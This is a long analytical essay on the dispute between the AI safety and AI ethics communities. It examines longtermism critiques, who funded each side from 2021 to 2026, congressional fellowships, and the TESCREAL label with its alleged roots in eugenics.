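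Cremer described colleagues' reactions to the paper in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The colleagues had disagreed over whether to publish it and whether effective altruist funders might then refuse to support the authors and their institutes. Their disagreement is evidence that researchers feared losing funding, but it does not show that any funder punished them. One person who recommended grants replied on the forum that well-argued criticism would count in an applicant's favour. Still, researchers who depend on a few donors may withhold criticism even if no donor asks them to.

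### Extinction risk without longtermism

Some people in AI safety thought that arguments about longtermism missed the point. If AI might kill everyone within a few decades, the victims would include people alive now, and nobody needs a theory about unborn people to want to prevent that. The forum post mentions this reply only briefly, but the reply is the most direct answer to Torres's two buttons, because it means that both choices affect living people.

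A 1 percent chance that AI will kill everyone now alive would deserve serious attention even if no one were ever born again. About eight billion people are alive, so the expected toll would be about 80 million deaths, twice the 40 million civilian deaths that Torres gives for the Second World War.

How much money AI safety deserves also depends on how far the money reduces the risk. Suppose, as in the table above, that $1 billion reduces it by 1 in 100,000. Counting only people alive today, that would save 80,000 expected lives at $12,500 each. The best charities working on present problems save a life for about $4,000, so they would do roughly three times as much good per dollar. If the same $1 billion reduced the risk by 1 in 10,000, each life would cost $1,250 and AI safety would do more good per dollar than those charities. Without future people in the count, AI safety is therefore one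 good cause among several, and its rank depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody knows.

Bostrom had reached a similar result in 2003. He assumed that extinction would shorten the lives of people then alive by an average of 40 years, and that none of them would live long enough to benefit from settling space. He wrote that on those assumptions a utilitarian who cared mainly about existing people should treat existential risk as "a very important but not completely dominating concern".

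The reply therefore refutes the claim that only a longtermist could worry about extinction, but it does not support the stronger claim that reducing extinction risk should come before nearly everything else. It also does not persuade someone who thinks uncontrollable AI is impossible, because that person expects none of the eight billion deaths. The remaining disagreement is about the probability of disaster, which had divided the two communities before anyone brought up longtermism.

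### How AI ethics took up the critique

The critique suited AI ethics researchers because it explained the neglect of present harms, which they had already noticed. Crawford had attributed this neglect largely to the social position of those who set the agenda. Torres argued that some of those people also held a theory by which present harms mattered less. If Torres was right, more evidence of discrimination would not change their minds.

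Gebru needed little persuading, because an acquaintance had described to her years earlier the same reasoning that Torres found in published philosophy, and she had thought it ridiculous. She attacked effective altruism's influence on AI in an essay for Wired in late 2022, soon after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded longtermist causes. Academic philosophers also criticized longtermism. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) described it as an outgrowth of effective altruism, which had first focused on global poverty and the treatment of farm animals.

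The critique applied to Bostrom, to several Oxford philosophers and to donors who had adopted their priorities. It had much less to do with the AI safety problems that Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016, since a robot that switches off its own vision is faulty regardless of how many people live in the future. An engineer who worked on such faults because she expected dangerous AI in her own lifetime would not have recognised herself in Torres's essays, and might well have been insulted by the charge that her field placed little value on living people.

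## Who paid for AI safety and AI ethics

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an effective altruist, and his charity, the FTX Future Fund, had become one of the largest donors to AI safety within months of opening that February. Weeks after the bankruptcy, Wired published an essay by Gebru (2022), *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*. Gebru wrote that the scandal had led people to examine effective altruism closely, but that they had written less about its influence on AI research. She said it was creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in that field.

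Her argument runs roughly as follows:

- Billionaires who support effective altruism pay for AI safety, because they believe advanced AI threatens humanity's future.
- Researchers need money, so they work on the problems these donors care about.
- Some of the money goes to companies that promise to build powerful AI safely. They build very large models of their own to do it, and the race speeds up.

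Crawford had complained in 2016 that worries about superintelligence drew money and attention to the wrong problem. Gebru's complaint was more serious because, if she was right, the money also made present harms worse by paying for more of the systems that cause them.

### Anthropic and the workshop prizes

Gebru's main example of such a company was Anthropic, which had raised $704 million with help from effective altruist billionaires. Her total is correct, since Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022.

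She was also right about the investors. Jaan Tallinn led the first round, according to Anthropic, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, took part. Other investors in that round included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit that also funds AI safety. Bankman-Fried led the second round, which supplied more than 80 percent of the total. The six investors Anthropic named in that round included Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, who worked for Bankman-Fried's companies. Anthropic did not publish each investor's share.

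These investors bought shares rather than making grants, and no charity's budget shrank by the $704 million that Anthropic raised. But the investment meant that some of the people who paid for research into the dangers of AI could also profit from a company building it. This is a conflict of interest, though it doesn't show that any donor distorted a research finding to protect an investment.

Gebru's other example was a workshop on machine-learning safety that offered $100,000 in prizes at NeurIPS, the field's largest academic conference. Dan H, who announced the workshop on the Effective Altruism Forum, described it as the first at a leading machine-learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. Half of the money was for the best papers, and the rest was for researchers who could "adequately explain how their work relates to AI x-risk" (existential risk).

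The second set of prizes is good evidence that donors influenced what researchers wrote about. The workshop welcomed papers on making systems resist attack, on detecting unexpected behaviour and on cyberdefence. Researchers could work on any of these without thinking about extinction, and the prizes gave them a reason to think about it. Sceptics could enter, but they too had to discuss extinction. Dan H did not say who funded the prizes. The FTX Future Fund is a plausible candidate, since it gave $30,000 that year for prizes at a computer vision conference.

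Gebru's claim about the race is the hardest to check. Anthropic had about 40 employees in 2022 and said it would spend the new money on "large-scale experimental infrastructure", because some safety problems appear only in large models. Anthropic did become one of the leading developers. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), named Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) as signs that progress had accelerated.

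But the race had started before Anthropic had any money. *Stochastic Parrots*, which appeared within months of Anthropic's founding, already criticised the race. By early 2025 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion, only about a tenth of it from its first investors. Those investors probably mattered more than that fraction suggests, since a company of 40 people with no product has few other sources of money. They paid for one more serious competitor, which gave the others another reason to hurry, but "creating a race" is too strong a description.

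### Campus groups and congressional fellows

In 2023 two newspapers investigated how effective altruist money had reached students and government. Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post covered the students in *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Many campus AI safety clubs had leaders on a new Open Philanthropy fellowship. The clubs taught machine learning and helped members find jobs at AI start-ups or safety non-profits. One organiser, Gabriel Mukobi, had just graduated from Stanford and hoped to make it a centre for safety work.

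The article put Open Philanthropy's spending at nearly half a billion dollars and said that student leaders could receive as much as $80,000 a year. An Open Philanthropy employee said the first figure was a fair total for eight years if it included some broader work on existential risk and effective altruism. The employee added that less than 5 percent of that total had gone to student groups and courses.

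Five percent of half a billion dollars is still $25 million, and small grants to students can have large effects. In 2019, according to Berger's letter, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that students connected with Stanford had started as a side project. Its first class had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, takes about 100 people at a time, accepts 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger rightly presents the grant as one of his organisation's best early bets. The grant also supports Gebru's claim that donors can shape a field, since they paid to train many of the people in it.

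That October, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico warned that the network was pushing policymakers to give extinction risk higher priority, which might draw attention away from other concerns and help AI companies with ties to the network. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that the Horizon Institute, which ran the fellowship, had received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy.

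Deborah Raji, whose paper had compared the safety agenda with real accidents, criticised a licensing system for AI companies that she believed Open Philanthropy was promoting. She argued that only some companies could meet the terms of a licence, so the system "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". *Big money AI tech network has tentacles throughout Washington*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, repeated her criticism along with the reply from Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman. Levine said that Horizon was a separate organisation, and that its founders had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy when they began the fellowship, until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. He denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in how Horizon chose, trained or placed the fellows.

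His answer deals with who picked the fellows, but a donor doesn't need to pick them if it has chosen an organisation that shares its priorities. Open Philanthropy itself took some credit for influencing policy, writing in its review of 2023 that its grantees had contributed to the British AI safety summit and the US executive order on AI.

Open Philanthropy listed its grants in a public database, and Politico noted that the arrangement with Congress was legal, so Lazzaro (2023) went too far in Fortune by describing this influence as covert. Still, a constituent who met one of these advisers would have had little reason to look in the database. Raji's objection to licences is stronger, though it depends on how a government writes them. A rule that covered only the largest models would exempt most small companies, and it would restrain Anthropic and OpenAI as well as protect them.

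AI ethics had its own donors in Washington. In November 2023 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar and Open Society, announced a joint initiative on AI to coincide with a speech by Vice President Kamala Harris. Some of their projects aimed to help policymakers understand the technology and write fairer policy. Both sides were paying to influence the government, but the foundations had no similar network of advisers inside congressional offices, or at least none that a newspaper had reported on.

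AI safety's opponents on the opposite side from Gebru later also charged that billionaires had bought the debate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blamed "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's bad opinion of AI. Sacks accused the safety donors of turning consumers against the industry, whereas Gebru had accused them of speeding it up.

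### What each side spent

No single figure covers the funding of either community, and the published figures count different things. Tallinn's totals come from his own reports, *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022) and *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025). Open Philanthropy's figures from 2024 onwards come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The 2025 figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn's main channel for grants, comes from the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026). The other figures for AI safety are estimates based on lists of grants.

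| Year | Funder | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $22 million | His grants to all causes |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | about $32 million | AI safety grants from February to August, some of which it may never have paid |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | about $46 million | AI safety grants |
| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $30 million | AI safety grants |
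| 2023 | Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar, Open Society and six others | more than $200 million | Public-interest work on AI, with no period given |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $168 million | Technical AI safety, security and building up the field |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $51 million | His grants to all causes |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $351 million | The same as in 2024 |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35 million | All its grants |
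| 2025 to 2030 | Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations | $500 million | AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, work and security |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | more than $1 billion expected | The same as in 2024 |

Some of these rows overlap because most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Tallinn. Open Philanthropy's spending jumps between 2023 and 2024 partly because of a change in what the figures include. Its technical AI safety team alone gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025.

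The estimates of yearly spending on AI safety also leave out a gift large enough that it could change any comparison. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, nearly as much as Anthropic had raised when Gebru wrote her essay.

The foundations' $200 million is the figure most easily misread, because sources describe it differently. Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* says the ten foundations are "collectively contributing" more than that sum. Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reported it as money they would invest in future. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* says they already "have $200 million invested in this field", so the pledge may include grants they had made before they announced it.

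If the $200 million covered three years, for example, it came to about $67 million a year. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund spent about $76 million on AI safety in 2023. The main charitable donors on each side would then have been spending similar amounts, although Gebru's essay and the newspapers gave a different impression. Gebru herself faced a much larger gap, since foundations had started DAIR with $3.7 million and investors had given Anthropic 190 times as much.

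Her essay also appeared just as AI safety was losing one of its main donors, the Future Fund, which closed in November 2022. Some recipients worried they would have to return their grants. According to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, four new effective altruist grant-makers committed between $8.5 million and $9.7 million in 2023. Some of that money may have come from existing donors, and not all of it was for AI.

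### The gap in 2026

Funding for the two sides is no longer close. In March 2026 Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's spending on AI might not rise dramatically that year. In August alone it committed $352 million, more than it did in the same categories in all of 2025. Coefficient Giving attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and its wish to prepare its grantees for new donors. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists ten other grant-makers, and its estimates for 2026 total about $1.8 billion, with some money counted twice.

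Humanity AI is the foundations' main response. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* describes a five-year programme. The commitment averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend in 2026. Six of the programme's ten founding members had joined the 2023 pledge. Each foundation makes most of its grants itself, as in MacArthur's *$10 million to advance AI by and for people*, and they share a smaller fund.

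That fund made its first grants in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million for 12 organisations, including $500,000 each for DAIR and the AI Now Institute. The remaining $10 million was for an open call. Humanity AI (2026) launched it on 10 September for American non-profits whose projects let communities decide whether and how to use AI.

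Humanity AI is only a rough proxy for AI ethics funding. It also pays for journalism and art, and one of its first grants went to the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute. Ford and the other funders also make grants outside it. But the estimate could be well off and still leave a large gap, because the difference is tenfold. Resolution received 320 times the amount of DAIR's latest grant.

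### Money from the technology companies

The figures above leave out most of what companies spend. An estimate from about 2023 put the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British start-up Conjecture at between 25 and 95 people, costing around $32 million a year, which was comparable to a large donor's yearly grants. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a $10 million fund for safety testing in October 2023, and OpenAI announced another $10 million for outside researchers that December.

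Companies also paid for AI ethics work, including the first FAccT conference and Gebru and Mitchell's team at Google. The same estimate assumed that each DeepMind researcher cost $400,000 a year. At that rate, a team of about a dozen would have cost Google about $5 million a year. Google's treatment of that team is the best argument against relying on company funding, and it applies equally to safety researchers whose employers want to release a model.

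The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, now funds both AI safety work and community groups. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that the foundation will spend $250 million in 2026 on a programme that covers AI safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. The foundation has also given $50 million to community groups and promised another $50 million for 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The first round gave 208 organisations unrestricted grants of about $195,000 each. Most are local charities, and few are likely to spend the money investigating OpenAI.

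Donors who do not work for AI companies may still depend on them. Berger expects the AI boom to produce "a surge of new philanthropy". If it does, the companies' success will pay for much of the research into whether those companies are dangerous, and people who distrusted the arrangement in 2022 will have more reason to distrust it. AI ethics isn't completely independent of the tech industry either, since the Omidyar and Packard fortunes that help fund it came from eBay and Hewlett-Packard, though neither fortune depends on selling language models.

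### Where the money would otherwise have gone

Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety, probably would not have given that money to AI ethics instead. The complaint that AI safety takes money from AI ethics assumes that donors would have. Berger writes that Coefficient Giving tries to make each extra dollar do about as much good in one of its causes as in any other, and moves money between them when it doesn't. Those causes include global health, farm animals, pandemics, housing and economic growth, but not algorithmic bias or the working conditions of people who label data. By the beginning of 2025, AI safety had received about 12 percent of everything the organisation had given away.

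If Coefficient Giving spent less on AI safety, the money would probably go to causes like malaria prevention rather than AI ethics. It has set aside $175 million in 2026 for charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save and improve lives. Sick children in poor countries are therefore the most likely to have lost funding to AI safety, though Coefficient Giving is increasing its spending on them too. Tallinn would have been even less likely to fund AI ethics, since he gives mainly to prevent human extinction.

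Some safety donors have also given money to the ethics side. In one grant round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $2.5 million of $19.4 million through a separate fairness track. The Future of Life Institute has given money to the association whose council includes Mitchell. These grants suggest that some safety donors will pay for work on fairness when someone they trust proposes it. Ford and MacArthur probably would not have given their $200 million to research on superintelligence.

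The charge is stronger when applied to public money. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million. The other $15 million came from a public budget that fairness researchers could also compete for. If Open Philanthropy's offer persuaded the agency to start the programme, a private donor steered $15 million of public money towards AI safety. But the agency might have chosen the subject anyway.

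If safety funding harmed AI ethics, it probably did so mainly by drawing away potential researchers, who are harder to replace than money. For example, a computer science student equally worried about biased hiring software and uncontrollable AI might have joined a safety club that offered free training, paid summer work and introductions to employers, while a professor who studied hiring software had no money for an assistant. AI ethics would then have lost a researcher even though no donor had taken money from it. Nobody has measured how many such students there were, and many who joined safety clubs would otherwise have gone straight to a technology company.

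None of this would have reassured Gebru, because she objected to what the money built. The relevant comparison for her argument is a world in which Anthropic's early investors had put their $704 million into another business or left it where it was, and Anthropic had stayed a small research group. An effective altruist would reply that OpenAI and Google would then have raced each other with one fewer careful competitor. Whether that world would have been safer depends on how much more careful Anthropic is than its rivals and how much faster they moved because of Anthropic.

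## The TESCREAL label

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that, according to Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, drive the effort to build AGI. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru's essay on funding had criticised what effective altruist donors paid for. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), which she wrote with Torres, argued that the desire to build AGI had its roots in eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

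### How the acronym arose

At a Truthdig event on 28 July 2023, Torres said that the acronym began as a way to save space. Gebru and Torres were drafting a paper about the ideologies that had shaped AI, and they kept having to list them after people's names. Nearly the whole list applied to Nick Bostrom, whom Torres described as a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s, expected a technological "singularity", was a close colleague of the leading cosmist, had strong ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism.

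Gebru proposed the paper because she wanted to write about eugenics. According to Truthdig's transcript, she found it almost impossible to get to the point, because details about who had belonged to which institute, and who had invested in it, kept interrupting the draft. She had expected the connection between eugenics and AGI to be subtle. Then she and her co-author read the first book on AGI, published in 2007 by the computer scientist Ben Goertzel and a collaborator. Gebru went on to read Goertzel's writing on cosmism, which was new to her, and concluded that he wanted AGI in order to create beings who would no longer be human.

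Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, describes being an active member of "the TESCREAL movement" from 2009 to 2019. Torres gave three reasons for leaving: reading scholars who were not white men, finding the philosophical arguments weaker than expected, and learning how often utopian movements had turned violent. Torres first used the term "longtermism" when criticizing the outlook. Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* explains that Torres came to prefer "TESCREALism" because it better captured the range of ideas behind it.

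The acronym spread long before the paper appeared. Gebru summarised some of the paper's findings in a 40-minute talk. In May 2023 Dave Troy explained the acronym in the Washington Spectator, and a Financial Times column discussed the idea nine days later. Torres's long account in Truthdig, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, followed on 15 June. First Monday published the paper in April 2024, in a special issue on AI and the consolidation of power. For *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Tech Policy Press interviewed the issue's editors together with Torres and Shazeda Ahmed, whose ethnography of AI safety also came out that year.

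Some critics responded before the paper came out, so they were answering talks and magazine articles, which made the claims more loosely than an academic paper would. Even after publication, critics wrote mostly about Torres, who had published far more on the subject than Gebru.

### The seven ideologies

Globaia, an educational organisation, has made a digest of the paper that lists leading figures for each ideology.

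| Ideology | What its followers believe | People listed |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to transform their bodies and minds, until they become "posthuman". | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom, David Pearce, Max More |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and the human lifespan should grow without limit, with the help of technology and free markets. | Max More, Tom Morrow, Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
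| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon surpass people, and change will then become too fast to understand. | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe itself. | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason with less bias, and AI is among the most important subjects to reason about. | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Jaan Tallinn, Peter Thiel, Vitalik Buterin |
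| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can. | William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Nick Bostrom, Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Longtermism | The very long-term future is a key moral priority, or the chief one. | Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves, Elon Musk |

Torres sees transhumanism as the backbone of the bundle and longtermism as the "galaxy brain" on top, which combines the other ideas into a single account of what the future should be. In Torres's view, effective altruism arose when rationalists turned from improving their reasoning to improving their morals, and longtermism followed when effective altruists learned how many people the universe could hold.

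Several terms in the acronym overlap. Extropianism and singularitarianism are both kinds of transhumanism, and Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* calls cosmism a near-synonym of extropianism. The essay is the fullest criticism of the label, and it appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism.

### Descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres divide the history of eugenics into two waves. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, dates the first wave from Francis Galton's work, in the decades after Darwin, to its decline in the 1970s. Its supporters encouraged people with traits they admired to have more children, and tried to stop people they considered unfit from having any. The second wave followed advances in genetic engineering that made it conceivable to alter people within one generation. Gebru and Torres present the seven ideologies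 as examples of this second wave.

Transhumanism's descent from eugenics is well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Torres said at the Truthdig event that transhumanism is "uncontroversially" a form of liberal eugenics, which leaves the choice to individuals instead of the state. The link between Huxley and the later movements is weaker. Effective altruism began with a focus on global poverty, and its connection to eugenics is mainly through people such as Bostrom, who were involved in both effective altruism and transhumanism.

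How much the word "eugenics" should count against transhumanists depends on what was wrong with the older kind. If the wrong was compulsion, a couple who both carry a gene for a fatal childhood disease do not repeat it by choosing an embryo without the gene, since no official has forced them. A clinic might also rank embryos by predicted intelligence, and its customers might begin to look down on children whose parents could not afford the service. Nobody would have been forced, but the clinic would have brought back the belief that clever people are worth more than others. Torres also argues that a voluntary programme would restrict people's freedom in practice.

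The more damaging evidence therefore concerns attitudes that Gebru and Torres say are still widespread in these communities. They point to leading figures who approvingly cited Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence, and to Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which listed "dysgenic pressures" alongside nuclear war. Bostrom used the term for the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones, although he wrote that evolution was probably too slow for this to matter before other developments overtook it.

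In 2023 Carla Zoe Cremer, who had co-written *Democratising Risk*, described another example, a metric that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested for scoring people's potential value. It subtracted points for an IQ of 100, which is average, and added them only above 120. People who worked on poverty or climate change got low scores, and those who worked on AI got the highest. Testing a metric does not make it policy, but this one is hard to reconcile with the principle that everyone counts equally, and it came from an organisation central to the movement.

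The best-known evidence was an email by Bostrom. In January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the archive of the extropians' mailing list for embarrassing material, he published an apology for a message he had sent to the list in 1996, when he was a student. In it he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and he included a racial slur. He repudiated the email and called his use of the slur repulsive. But he did not say whether he thought genes contributed to differences in ability between groups, and left that question to people who knew more about it.

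Many readers thought Bostrom had withdrawn the insult but not the claim. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned the email, and effective altruists argued on their forum about whether the apology was good enough. Bostrom later reported that an Oxford University inquiry had found that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

The email made it much harder to treat the eugenics charge as a dispute about past biologists, because Bostrom had written *Superintelligence* and defined existential risk for the field. According to Globaia, Gebru and Torres cite other messages from 1996 in which prominent members of the list ranked races by intelligence, while some members worried that the press would call transhumanists neo-eugenicists.

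More recent evidence came in 2024, when The Guardian reported on a conference at a former hotel in California that rationalists and effective altruists used for events. One attendee called himself a "liberal eugenicist", and the newspaper linked some of the speakers to racists.

This evidence shows that such attitudes exist and that some of the people who held them were influential, but not how common they are. Torres said that once you start looking for discriminatory attitudes in these communities, "they show up everywhere", but a researcher who searches decades of mailing lists for offensive remarks will find some in almost any large group. To show that such attitudes were unusually common, someone would have to survey members and compare them with, say, other software engineers or philosophers.

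### Whether origins discredit a view

Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation. Several of the people who built modern statistics after him were also eugenicists, and some worked on statistics in order to study human heredity. AI ethics researchers use these statisticians' methods when they measure whether software treats one group worse than another. Few people would call an audit racist for that reason, because an auditor can check whether a method is sound regardless of who invented it.

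The same is true of the claim that advanced AI might kill everyone, which depends on what machines will be able to do and whether people will be able to control them. Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society has no bearing on either. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics and traces their rhetoric to Christian and left-wing arguments of the early and mid-twentieth century. If a position's origins could refute it, that post would be as damaging to Gebru and Torres as their paper is to longtermists.

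History matters more for values, because people can inherit an assumption without examining it. Someone who describes a good future as one full of vastly more intelligent beings may never have asked why intelligence should be the measure. Learning that eugenicists used the same measure is a good reason to ask, though answering the question takes a separate argument. The person might find a defence that doesn't rely on eugenic ideas, or find that there isn't one.

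### Shared members and institutions

Gebru said she and Torres chose a single acronym because the people it describes "all go to the same conferences" and take part in each other's movements. Torres said Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had shared office space with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years.

Five of the eighteen people in the table appear more than once, which gives some idea of how much the ideologies overlap. Max More links transhumanism with extropianism, and MacAskill and Ord link effective altruism with longtermism. Only Bostrom and Yudkowsky connect any of the first four ideologies, which are mostly older, with any of the last three. The table is a selection, and a longer one would surely show more connections. But the overlap is greatest among the people who matter most for AI safety, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky are also two of those who did most to develop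 the argument about extinction risk.

Cosmism fits the label worst, and Goertzel is the only cosmist in the table. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked on a podcast in December 2024 that he was apparently great friends with cosmists, although "I've never in my life met a cosmist". Torres could answer that Goertzel matters because he popularised the term AGI, but his importance in the history of AGI doesn't make cosmism a movement that rationalists belong to.

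Gebru and Torres apply the word "TESCREAList" to people who seem to them to endorse any or all of the seven ideologies. Because this definition is so loose, the overlap proves less than it would under a stricter one. A nurse who reads about effective altruism and starts giving a tenth of her salary to a charity that distributes malaria nets would qualify, even if she had never thought about AGI and would be horrified by eugenics. The New Zealand writer Danyl McLauchlan said in 2024 that effective altruists like her were astounded to find themselves included in a malevolent eugenics conspiracy.

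### Shared values

Gebru and Torres also argue that the seven ideologies share a vision of the future. In this vision, people become immortal or digital, settle space and create enormous amounts of value if AGI goes well, but everyone dies if it goes badly. They compare these outcomes to religious teaching about heaven and the end of the world. Writing in a Catholic magazine, Sammons (2026) also compares the movement to religion, calling it "an ape of Catholicism" in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*.

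Gebru thought the ideologies also shared a wish to maximise some quantity, usually happiness. Torres's example was a LessWrong post in which Yudkowsky asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck in the eye. He added up the discomfort and chose the torture as the lesser evil. Torres considered this typical of people who treat emotion as an obstacle to clear thinking.

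Brennan replies that moral philosophers of every kind discuss repugnant cases, such as whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire, and that Torres is really objecting to analytic ethics. Hardly anyone acts on such puzzles, but effective altruists do act on some of what philosophers conclude, and Brennan admits that the danger comes from doing so. Effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument beyond a certain point. Brennan describes some who accept the argument about AI but reject other longtermist conclusions, and others who try to prevent engineered pandemics and also spend a fifth of their pay on malaria nets. These people find it awkward to explain why they stopped where they did.

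That is a reasonable defence of how most members behave. It is less reassuring about the most powerful ones, since each member decides how far to follow the movement's ideas. Brennan points out that the movement universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud, but it did so after the fraud came to light.

Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, made a harsher criticism in June 2023 on the blog of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. They called the attack on TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that grouped together philosophies with incompatible principles. Extropians, for instance, wanted free markets and minimal government, while Yudkowsky wants governments to ban some kinds of computing.

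The label's opponents are wrong to call it a conspiracy theory, because it is a claim about shared beliefs, which people published under their own names. Their point about contradictions is stronger, and scholars with no stake in defending transhumanism have made a similar one. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how people talk about AGI, notes that the term has no agreed definition. It warns that critics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

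Brennan gives a more careful account of what these people share. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build AGI without killing everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays AI is to blame for deaths, because AI could save sick and starving people. They can have this argument only because they agree that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars.

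Brennan compares the groups under the label to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. Brennan says the label can help outsiders puzzled by Silicon Valley see these unspoken assumptions, but thinks Torres is wrong to treat the premises of a conversation as a creed that everyone in it has accepted.

### Influence on the companies

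Gebru told the history of the leading AGI companies as a series of panics. DeepMind set out to build AGI, with money from Musk and Thiel. When Google bought it, people afraid of what Google might do founded OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff then decided it was not careful enough and left to found Anthropic. Gebru remembered being so angry when OpenAI was announced that she wrote herself a letter about it. She saw the founders as a very similar group of people who had appointed themselves to save humanity.

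The founding of the three competing laboratories is the best evidence for the paper's claim about influence. Both fear of AGI and hope for it led people to start these companies. Someone who had never thought about superintelligence would have had little reason to start a company to keep the wrong people from building it first.

The paper's claim about funding is less convincing. According to Jaiswal, the paper says that a group of current and former billionaires has contributed tens of billions of dollars to the bundle. The group includes Tallinn and Moskovitz, who pay for AI safety research, and Andreessen, who thinks fear of AI is itself dangerous. Grants to AI safety total far less, so the figure presumably includes investments made at least partly for profit.

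Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies machine intelligence, told Religion News Service in May 2026 that the TESCREAL account was "highly polemical" and ignored many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which answers the complaint about tone but not the one about history. Google could develop BERT to improve its search engine without believing in a posthuman future. Gebru herself said that the pioneers of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had worked for decades outside the TESCREAL bundle before their field merged with it.

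Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI do not subscribe to the TESCREAL ideologies, and Brennan says that many have never heard of them. A company can still pursue its founders' goal with employees who don't share it, but the founders' beliefs explain less of what the industry does as it grows beyond them. By 2023 Microsoft had its own commercial reasons to pay for OpenAI's models. The ideologies probably explain why a few people tried to build AGI when most researchers thought the idea was silly, but they explain much less about why the largest companies in the world joined in after the products began to sell.

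### Systems without a defined scope

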